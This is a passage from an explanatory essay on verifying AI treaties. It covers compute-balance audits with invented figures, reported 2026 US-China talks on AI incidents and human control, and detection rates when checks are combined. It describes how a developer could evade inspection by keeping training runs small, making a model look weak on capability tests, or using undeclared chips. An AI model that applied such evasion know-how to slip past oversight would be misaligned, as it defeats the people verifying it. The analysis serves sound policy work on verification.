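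Under the combined agreement, the scientific model would get its exemption, and the unsuccessful project could continue under observation. The commercial run, the state project and the run that changes purpose would all be large enough to require inspection, so the result would depend on the capability tests. The small run would still be below the threshold.

### A compute balance

An inspector can also check whether a developer's account of its chips adds up. The following figures are invented.

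A developer has 100,000 chips and declares that 60% of them serve customers. Inspectors use meters on the network cables to measure how much text goes out. After 90 days, they calculate that 20% of the chips, working at normal speed, could have produced all of that text.

total, as before: 216 million chip-hours

declared for customers: 60% = 129.6 million

consistent with the meters: 20% = 43.2 million

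unexplained: 86.4 million chip-hours

At the speed and utilization in the earlier examples, each chip-hour provides 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so the unexplained hours could supply about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer could have used them for a training run above 10^26 FLOP, but the balance does not show that it did.

The gap could have several innocent explanations. The developer may keep chips free for busy periods. If peak demand is three times the average, a company that needs 60% of its chips at the busiest hour will use only 20% on average, which accounts for the whole gap. Or the model may reason at length before answering. If two-thirds of what it writes is reasoning that customers never receive, the meters will not count it, and this would also explain the whole gap. The company may also have overestimated its sales, or inspectors may have calibrated their meters on a faster model.

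UNSCOM could rule out most innocent explanations for Iraq's growth media, because Iraq had bought enough to supply its hospitals for almost two centuries. Here the gap is only a factor of three, in an industry where a product's sales can easily be triple or a third of what its maker expected.

Inspectors can still use the balance to decide what to ask next. Electricity use would help them tell idle chips from busy ones. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and perhaps 100 when idle, so the 40,000 chips in question would use about 28 megawatts if busy and 4 if idle. If they were busy, inspectors could ask for the hidden reasoning and rerun a sample of it. They would have grounds for an accusation if the reruns did not match, or if power use followed the pattern typical of training.

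How many chip-hours the developer has to account for depends on the limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 69.4 million chip-hours. If the developer accounted for 17 million of its 86.4 million, about a fifth, and inspectors confirmed what the chips were doing in those hours, too few would remain for such a run. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to account for more than 99%.

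Under a purpose-based rule, the same gap would cast doubt on the company's claim that it mainly serves customers, even if the missing chips had done no training. It would not show what the company's model can do, which is what a capability-based rule limits.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A government that asks such a question needs someone on the other side to answer it. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each could privately raise doubts about the other's compliance with their arms agreements. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they do not yet have a binding agreement on it.

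*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on September 24 that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. After the Washington summit that week, each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both accounts cover the channel for incidents and the November talks on AI's risks and benefits. The White House described a dialogue on "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text says "AI." According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording," but did not adopt it.

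Neither text defines an incident. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it is also unclear what information each side would have to share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country might be one trigger for a notification. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

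The exchange of testing practices that Bessent outlined on November 10 includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control," according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more AI cooperation but no major breakthrough. Neither government appears to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue.

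Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that none of the written statements from the talks included that understanding. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

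The two governments have not said what an agreement would verify. Their talk of testing models is closest to a capability-based rule, and "human control" sounds a little like a rule about activity, though Xi did not mention automated research. So far they have only discussed these ideas. They could exchange testing methods for years without agreeing that any test result would make a model illegal.

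The United States has gone slightly further with its own companies. Under a voluntary accord from September, six of them have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to agree on minimum standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027. Folha de Pernambuco's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reported these deadlines in December. The auditors will monitor the safety of the companies' models, including biological and cyber risks. Their work might eventually provide the domestic reports that Triolo thinks an incident channel needs, but the accord does not limit the scale of training, what a model may do or automated research.

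Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that the present relationship between the US and China allows. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. The history of arms control somewhat supports his view. Wan and colleagues found the most intensive verification in treaties such as START I and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, where the two sides had similar reasons to demand access and similar power to insist on it. They scored verification under these two treaties at 59 and 54 out of 100, compared with 19 for the Biological Weapons Convention.

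### What combination leaves open

How many violations a combined agreement catches depends on whether a run is flagged for failing any one check or only for failing all of them. Suppose two checks make independent errors, and each catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant runs.

| | Violations caught | Innocent runs accused |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 70% | 10% |
| Accuse if either check fails | 91% | 19% |
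| Accuse only if both fail | 49% | 1% |

The combined agreement resembles the bottom row. Inspectors would examine only runs above a certain scale, and a model would be illegal only if it were too capable, so a cheat could escape by either keeping the run small or making the model look weak. In return, few honest companies would be accused. The treaty could catch more cheats by also banning the very largest runs, whatever the tests showed, but that would bring back the ban on honest commercial runs.

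No combination of checks can detect violations on chips that inspectors don't know about. If one violation in ten happens at a secret site, accusing a developer whenever either check fails would catch about 82% of all violations instead of 91%. Adding a third or fourth check at the declared sites could not raise the figure above 90%.

Small training runs remain a growing problem because, as training methods improve, runs below a fixed threshold can produce more capable models. Capability tests can still underestimate a model or come too late.

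A company could also stay just inside every limit. Suppose its model can do a week of research unaided, the treaty's limit is two weeks, and the company runs 30,000 copies with a few scientists assigning the next task each Monday. The company declared the training, and the model passed the test. To stop this, the treaty would need an activity-based rule as well, and the two governments would again have to decide how much supervision is enough.
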